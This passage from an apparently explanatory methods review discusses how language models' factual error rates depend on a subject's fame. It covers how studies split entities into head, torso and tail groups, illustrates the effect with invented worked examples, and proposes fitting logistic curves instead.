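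The reference source may also contain too little about famous people. Across the 20 models in the main test, the sources contradicted only 7% of the statements checked for precision, but they neither supported nor contradicted another 44%. Twenty web documents contained, on average, 41% of the information in 200. Twenty documents might be all that exist about a village mayor, but they leave out much that a model could correctly state about a president. Some of GPT-5.4's unsupported statements about popular subjects may therefore be true.

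The "least popular" subjects in this test aren't very obscure, either, because Giordano and Razniewski excluded anything with fewer than ten Wikidata statements or a Wikipedia article shorter than 2,000 characters. How researchers draw such boundaries can also change the slope.

Refusals affect precision and recall in opposite ways. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects, with 71% precision and 17% recall. With more reasoning, it returned 15 empty lists, and precision fell to 54% while recall rose to 31%. It also listed twice as many facts per subject, so the lower precision doesn't come only from the subjects it had previously skipped.

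### People in tests of 2026 models

No study of 2026 models appears to have repeated FActScore's comparison by fame using only people. The closest is Li's analysis of computer scientists, which measured recognition rather than errors.

Giordano and Razniewski tested 100 people but didn't divide them by fame. For all three models tested, people had the lowest combined score for precision and recall among the ten kinds of subject. GPT-5.4's precision was 69% for people, close to its 67% in the main test, so a precision score like FActScore would have shown nothing unusual. Its recall was only 13.5%, about half its usual level.

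GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, and for at most 16 of the 100 subjects of any other kind. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that it deliberately withheld answers, perhaps because of safety training. But if those 32 people were scored as zero recall, average recall for the other 68 was about 20%, which is still low. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 has less information about people picked at random from Wikipedia, most of whom are obscure. Asking it specific questions about the 32 would help distinguish the two explanations.

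The same researchers also asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as invented places and prizes, for which the right response is an empty list. Llama 4 Scout made up facts about 91 of them and DeepSeek V3.2 about only 43. But DeepSeek produced 1,944 false statements, about 45 for each name it made up facts about, while Llama produced 617. Llama therefore has the higher error rate by share of names, but DeepSeek has the higher rate by false statements per name asked about.

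## How people are sorted into fame groups

Most studies report the average error for each of a few fame groups, often called "head", "torso" and "tail". Researchers choose where each group begins and ends, and that choice can nearly double the gap in error between famous and obscure people, even if the model's answers stay the same.

### Five ways to draw the boundaries

Some studies group people by powers of ten, so that one group covers 10 to 99 views, the next 100 to 999, and so on. The groups are equally wide on a logarithmic scale but can contain very different numbers of people. *When Not to Trust Language Models* divides PopQA this way, and Min and colleagues divided their biographies in much the same way. The method gives a wide contrast in fame because the lowest group contains only the most obscure people.

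To form equal-sized groups, researchers rank the people in a sample by fame and cut the list into thirds or quarters. Fan and colleagues split PopQA's 14,267 questions into four equal groups. If the sample represents the population, this method shows how accurate a model is about typical people at each level of the ranking.

**Equal shares of page views.** Researchers work down the ranking and start a new group each time they reach a third of all page views. A randomly chosen page view is equally likely to fall in any of the three groups, so the groups reflect what readers typically look up.

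An 80/20 cut separates a small head of famous people, which is supposed to hold most of the attention or data, from everyone else. It compares the people who account for most lookups with the typical person.

Some researchers keep only the top and bottom of the fame ranking. This gives the widest contrast between groups, but it inflates correlations, as it did in Mozafari and colleagues' sample.

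"Head" covers 0.3% of Wikipedia's entities in Gottesman and colleagues' test of search methods, but the top 20% under an 80/20 cut.

Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, used an 80/20 cut to test how well models turn database facts into sentences. They took 20,000 entities from each of several Wikidata categories, such as artists, and set each category's cutoff at the number of statements that separates the top 20% from the rest. Separate cutoffs keep one category from dominating the top group, but an artist and a politician with the same number of statements can fall in different groups.

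The tail also included only entities with a Wikipedia article in exactly one of English, Italian and Spanish. This excluded entities below the 80/20 cut that had articles in two or three of those languages, so the contrast in fame is wider than the cut alone would give.

### The same twelve people under three rules

Here are twelve invented people, with their monthly page views and a model's error rate for each:

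| Views | Error rate | Powers of ten | Equal thirds | Equal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 6% | 10,000 or more | Top | Top |
| 12,000 | 10% | 10,000 or more | Top | Middle |
| 12,000 | 10% | 10,000 or more | Top | Middle |
| 9,000 | 14% | 1,000–9,999 | Top | Bottom |
| 6,000 | 18% | 1,000–9,999 | Middle | Bottom |
| 4,000 | 24% | 1,000–9,999 | Middle | Bottom |
| 2,000 | 34% | 1,000–9,999 | Middle | Bottom |
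| 1,400 | 40% | 1,000–9,999 | Middle | Bottom |
| 900 | 48% | 100–999 | Bottom | Bottom |
| 500 | 58% | 100–999 | Bottom | Bottom |
| 150 | 68% | 100–999 | Bottom | Bottom |
| 50 | 80% | 10–99 | Bottom | Bottom |

They have 72,000 views between them, so each attention group gets 24,000. The most famous person fills the top group alone, while the bottom group needs nine people. The three rules give these results:

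| Rule | Top group | Bottom group | Gap | Gap per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | 6.0% (1 person) | 42.7% (9 people) | 36.7 points | 27 points |
| Equal thirds | 10.0% (4 people) | 63.5% (4 people) | 53.5 points | 31 points |
| Powers of ten | 8.7% (3 people) | 80.0% (1 person) | 71.3 points | 29 points |

The fame slope, in the last column, is the gap divided by the distance between the two groups' average positions on the logarithmic scale. It hardly changes, although the gaps range from 37 to 71 points. Two studies may therefore report different gaps even when errors depend on fame equally strongly in both.

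An 80/20 cut is ambiguous for these people. The two most famous make up 17% of the group but have only half the views, and it takes the top five, or 42% of the group, to pass 80% of the views. Researchers using this rule need to say whether 20% of the people or 80% of the views sets the boundary.

#### Small groups

The group averages are also uncertain. If the twelve are a random sample from a larger population, the bottom third's 63.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points. For the nine people in the bottom attention group, the margin is about 18 points.

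If a fame group contains only one person, researchers can't calculate a margin of error that accounts for differences between people. Suppose the study asked 50 questions about the person with 50 views and the model got 40 wrong. A Wilson interval, a common way to express uncertainty about a percentage, runs from 67% to 89%. This range accounts only for chance in which questions the study asked about this person, and someone else with 50 views might have an error rate of 40%.

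*When Not to Trust Language Models* puts Wilson intervals on its graphs and, in one comparison, leaves out groups with fewer than 40 questions. It also drops 30 PopQA questions from its analysis of model size because their subjects fall below the lowest group. These exclusions avoid noisy averages, but the 30 questions are about the most obscure subjects in the set.

#### The typical person and the typical lookup

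The model's error rate is 34% when each of the twelve people counts equally. Weighting them by page views lowers it to 13%, because most lookups are for famous people, about whom the model makes fewer errors. Both figures are correct, but the first measures errors across people and the second across lookups.

Sorting people into groups that receive equal attention does not by itself give the error rate for the typical lookup. The bottom group's error rate is 42.7% when all nine people count equally, but most of the group's views go to the three people with at least 4,000. Weighted by views, the rate is 22.5%. A study that wants the rate for the typical lookup also has to choose people within each group in proportion to their views, or weight the results afterwards.

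### Head-to-Tail

*Head-to-Tail* popularized the rule of dividing entities into groups, called the head, torso and tail, that each receive an equal share of attention. Its 18,171 questions cover films, books, academic research and general subjects, so only some are about people. The researchers sorted each kind of entity separately, using votes or citations where they had them and otherwise the number of facts or works listed. They wrote 423 question templates and used each one equally often for the three groups. They left out films, papers and scholars from after 2020 and books from after 2015 to avoid unfairly low scores for new entities.

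The groups differ greatly in size. Among people in the film database, 34,903 are in the head, 87,645 in the torso and 7.1 million in the tail. The tail holds 98% of them, compared with 82% of computer science authors.

The models are from 2023 or earlier, so the results are history:

| | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, right | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4, wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
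| GPT-4, wrong as a share of questions answered | 37% | 37% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B, right | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, wrong as a share of questions answered | 65% | 71% | 86% |

Both models gave fewer right answers as popularity fell. GPT-4 also gave fewer wrong answers, because it replied "unsure" to 65% of the tail questions. The instructions offered that reply as an option. In a check on 150 questions, removing the option raised ChatGPT's share of wrong answers by 13 percentage points.

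Even the head group contains subjects who differ in fame. GPT-4 correctly answered 46.0% of the tenth of head questions with the most popular subjects. The head average also combines questions from different fields. GPT-4 answered 59.3% of head questions about film correctly, but only 15.8% of those about academia. A scholar in the head of a publication database is far less famous than an actor in the head of a film database.

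The researchers also grouped the questions by how common the relationship in each one was (for example, who wrote a book or where someone studied). The head had only 72 questions and the torso 450, so they merged the two and compared them with the 8,610 in the tail. GPT-4 did better on the common relationships (42.9% right against 36.8%), but ChatGPT did worse (18.6% against 22.3%). The 16 models showed no consistent pattern.

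### RiDiC

*The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) sorts entities into groups with equal shares of 2024 English page views, then uses the groups to build datasets with a chosen mix of popularity. Its 3,000 entities are rivers, natural disasters and car models, not people. The most-viewed group, called the head, contains only 81 of 40,914 rivers and 20 of 3,706 disasters, which receive a third of the views in their class.

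For each class, the researchers aimed for 100 entities from the head, 200 from the torso and 700 from the tail. They ran out of famous rivers and disasters, so they took every one and filled the gap from the tail. They then asked models to write about each entity, and a program checked the claims against its Wikipedia article. The table shows the share of claims the article supported:

| | Head | Torso | Tail |
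|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5, disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5, cars | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, rivers | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, disasters | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B, cars | 53% | 48% | 32% |

A model's overall score depends on how many items come from each fame group. GPT-5 scored 66% on disasters because 888 of the 1,000 disasters came from the tail, the least famous group. Weighting the three groups equally would raise its score to 79%.

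The tail is also less obscure than it looks. The researchers left out very short articles and those that editors had marked as incomplete, because a checker can't verify much against them. Leaving them out removed more than half of the rivers.

The choice of reference pages changed the gap too. When the program could also use pages from a Wikipedia search, the gap between GPT-5's scores for famous and obscure rivers shrank from 24 points to 13. Its score for famous rivers fell from 74% to 66%, and its score for obscure ones rose from 50% to 53%.

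The method would also work for people, though the results don't show how models perform on them. The program starts with a database query that lists every river, and a researcher could replace that query with one that lists judges or novelists. Researchers would need to take the same care with people who share a name as with rivers that do, such as the eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia.

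### A link that changes direction

Even a correlation calculated without groups depends on which part of the fame range a study covers. The clearest example comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, which tested models on the EntityQuestions questions that ask for the capital of a place. The models did well on the least-viewed places, badly on those in the middle and well again on the most-viewed.

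This is because many of the obscure places have the answer in their names. The capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille, so a model can answer correctly from the name alone. Fewer places of middling fame have such names, and models have learned too little about them to answer correctly without the hint.

Suppose the error rates are as follows:

| Page views | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
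|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 30% |

With each tenfold increase in fame, errors would rise by 25 points in a study of places with up to 1,000 views and fall by 25 points in a study of places with at least 1,000. A study of the whole range would find a correlation of zero, and one that compared only the least and most viewed places would find no difference. In PopQA, which has a different mix of places, the capital questions show a fairly strong positive correlation between popularity and accuracy.

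A model can sometimes guess the answer to a question about a person from the person's name. For example, it could guess that an obscure medieval monk called Hugh of Ashby was born in Ashby. A study of birthplaces that included many such monks would make models look well informed about little-known people.

### Claims of a threshold

Grouping people by fame can make a gradual rise in errors look like a sudden one, creating the impression that models fail below a certain level of fame, as some papers describe. Dividing the twelve people into groups with equal shares of attention gives error rates of 6%, 10% and 43%, from most to least famous, as if the model were reliable until fame fell below some level. Dividing them by powers of ten gives a steady rise of 9%, 26%, 58% and 80%.

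In *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4's film answers were 59.3% correct for the head, 55.0% for the torso and 10.9% for the tail. The tail includes everyone outside the most popular 2% of film people and every title outside roughly the top 0.06%, down to those with a handful of votes. An average over such a wide range can't show whether accuracy drops sharply at the boundary or declines gradually below it.

#### Thresholds in controlled experiments

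There is good evidence that real thresholds can exist. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training text. Above about 30%, its accuracy began to climb. Longer training didn't help much at low proportions. At 20%, the model still scored near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

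They explain this by limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall prediction errors more by learning the general patterns of web text than by memorising rarely seen biographies. Memorising the biographies becomes the better use of capacity once they are common enough or the model is large enough.

In that experiment, every biography appeared equally often, so the model began to learn them all at about the same point. Real facts differ in how often they appear and how hard they are to learn. Each fact might have its own threshold, but an average over thousands of facts would still rise smoothly. Gu and colleagues similarly note that sharp transitions may be less apparent in varied real-world data.

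#### Thresholds that depend on a target

Gu and colleagues also estimated thresholds for existing models on PopQA. Each threshold was the lowest number of page views at which accuracy on all subjects above it reached 60%. Larger models in the same family generally had lower thresholds.

Setting a fame threshold by target accuracy is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that accuracy drops sharply anywhere, because any steadily rising curve gives a threshold. For the twelve people, the threshold is 9,000 views for a target of 90% accuracy, 1,400 for 80% and 150 for 70%. The error rate doesn't jump at any of these points. At 1,400 views, for example, it is 40% for the person just above the threshold and 48% for the person just below.

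The PopQA system looks up a passage when the number of page views is below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the most right answers overall. It can be useful even if accuracy changes smoothly around it, because the system has to either look something up or not.

*LUMOS* (2026) provides evidence against the idea that models learn nothing about entities that appear fewer than some minimum number of times in ordinary training text. Models correctly answered between 54% and 68% of questions about entities that appeared only once in the corpus, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and larger models did better. Some of those correct answers may come from hints in the question or the answer options, so the result doesn't prove that one appearance is enough to learn a fact.

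### Whether larger models help only with the famous

On PopQA, larger models improved mainly on popular subjects, but Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *From Data to Knowledge*. They trained eight models on Wikipedia, four with about 200 million parameters and four with about 400 million, and tested them on multiple-choice facts of all kinds. For facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, the larger models were right 30.2% of the time on average, against 27.1% for the smaller ones. For more frequent facts, the averages were 84.1% and 83.4%.

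Part of the disagreement could come from where the groups lie. Suppose that a larger model halves the odds of an error for everybody, where the odds are the number of wrong answers for each right one:

| | Very obscure | Moderately known | Very famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, smaller model | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Error rate, larger model | 90.5% | 33.3% | 2.6% |
| Improvement | 4.5 points | 16.7 points | 2.4 points |

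Researchers who compared only the first two columns would conclude that size helps mainly with better-known people, while those who compared only the last two would conclude that it helps mainly with lesser-known people. The "rare" group in Christoph and colleagues' comparison includes facts that appear hundreds of times, so it extends well into the middle of the range.

Li found this pattern across seven levels of difficulty. A tenfold increase in model size raised accuracy by 7, 14, 28, 30, 22, 8 and 2 percentage points, from the easiest level to the hardest. The pattern is partly circular, because Li assigned questions to levels by which models could answer them. For example, a fourth-level question is one that a 235-billion-parameter model got right and a 32-billion-parameter model got wrong.

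In *Head-to-Tail*, whether a larger model helps more with popular or obscure entities also depends on the unit of measurement. Between the LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 6.9 points for the head (popular entities) and 3.3 for the tail (obscure ones), but the odds of a right answer rose by a factor of about 1.5 for the head and 1.7 for the tail.

Using too few groups can also hide a pattern. Fan and colleagues measured how much their extra training improved six models on PopQA. The average gains were 7.0, 5.2, 7.6 and 12.3 points, from the least popular quarter to the most popular. With only two groups, the gains would be 6.1 and 10.0 points, and the dip in the second quarter would disappear.

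### Fitting a curve

Researchers can avoid boundaries by estimating a curve from every individual answer. A suitable method is logistic regression, which predicts the chance of one of two outcomes, here a wrong answer or a right one:

log(p / (1 - p)) = a + f(log₁₀ F) + u

Here p is the chance of a wrong answer, F is the person's fame measure and a is a constant. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted error rate between 0% and 100%.

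The function f can be a straight line. For the twelve people, assuming the same number of questions about each, a straight line gives an error rate of about 77% for a person with 100 views, 42% for 1,000 and 14% for 10,000. But a straight line can't show a U-shape or a sudden drop. A spline, which is a flexible curve made of short pieces that join smoothly, is a better choice. Researchers can choose how much to limit its bending by checking its predictions on people they left out of the fit.

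The last term, u, is a random effect, which allows each person's error rate to be higher or lower than the curve predicts. It is needed because answers about the same person are not independent. If a model has confused Judge Clark with a namesake, for example, it may get many questions about her wrong. Suppose a study asks 50 questions about each of the twelve people, and answers about the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 600 answers then give only as much information about the average error rate as about 100 independent answers would, since 600 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 100. Without the random effect, the study's estimates would appear much more precise than they are.

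Researchers can add terms for occupation and for the kind of fact. They can also let the curve differ between models, which tests whether a larger model reduces errors more at some levels of fame than at others. They average the predictions over everybody to estimate the error rate for a typical person, and weight them by page views to estimate it for a typical lookup.

Christoph and colleagues tested whether a curve gives more stable results than groups do. They drew two sets of 1,000 facts, one with 80% rare facts and the other with 80% common ones. A model's plain accuracy differed substantially between the sets. A weighted average over frequency groups differed less, and the steepness of a fitted curve differed least.

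Their curve also shows why the shape needs to be flexible. They assumed that the chance of a right answer is

1 - L₀ - x₀ / (1 + x)^α

where x is how often the fact appears, α differs between models, and L₀ and x₀ are the same for all of them. For their best model, the estimates imply 62% accuracy at 1,000 appearances and 71% at 10,000. Yet that model answered 85% of the facts with at least 1,024 appearances correctly. The curve can still rank models, but it seems to understate how well they do on the most common facts.

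A curve is uncertain at the ends of the range, where there are few people, and it can't correct for a noisy fame measure. People with zero views still need separate treatment.

### Are groups easier to read?

The main argument for using fame groups instead of fitting a curve is that groups are easier to understand. Most readers can understand that a model was wrong 58% of the time about people with 100 to 999 views, but few can interpret the coefficients of a spline. Group averages also don't depend on a statistical model that might fit badly.

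Instead of the coefficients, researchers can publish the predicted error rates at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 views, each with a margin of error. This table is as short as one for three groups, and its numbers are easier to compare between studies, because "people with 1,000 views" means the same thing in any study that counts views in the same way, while "the tail" depends on who else is in the sample.

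It is reasonable to worry that a curve fits the data badly, and grouping people is a good way to check. Researchers can plot the group averages on the same graph as the curve. This comparison would have exposed the poor fit for common facts in Christoph and colleagues' study. If researchers also publish each person's fame measure and results, readers can regroup the people however they prefer.
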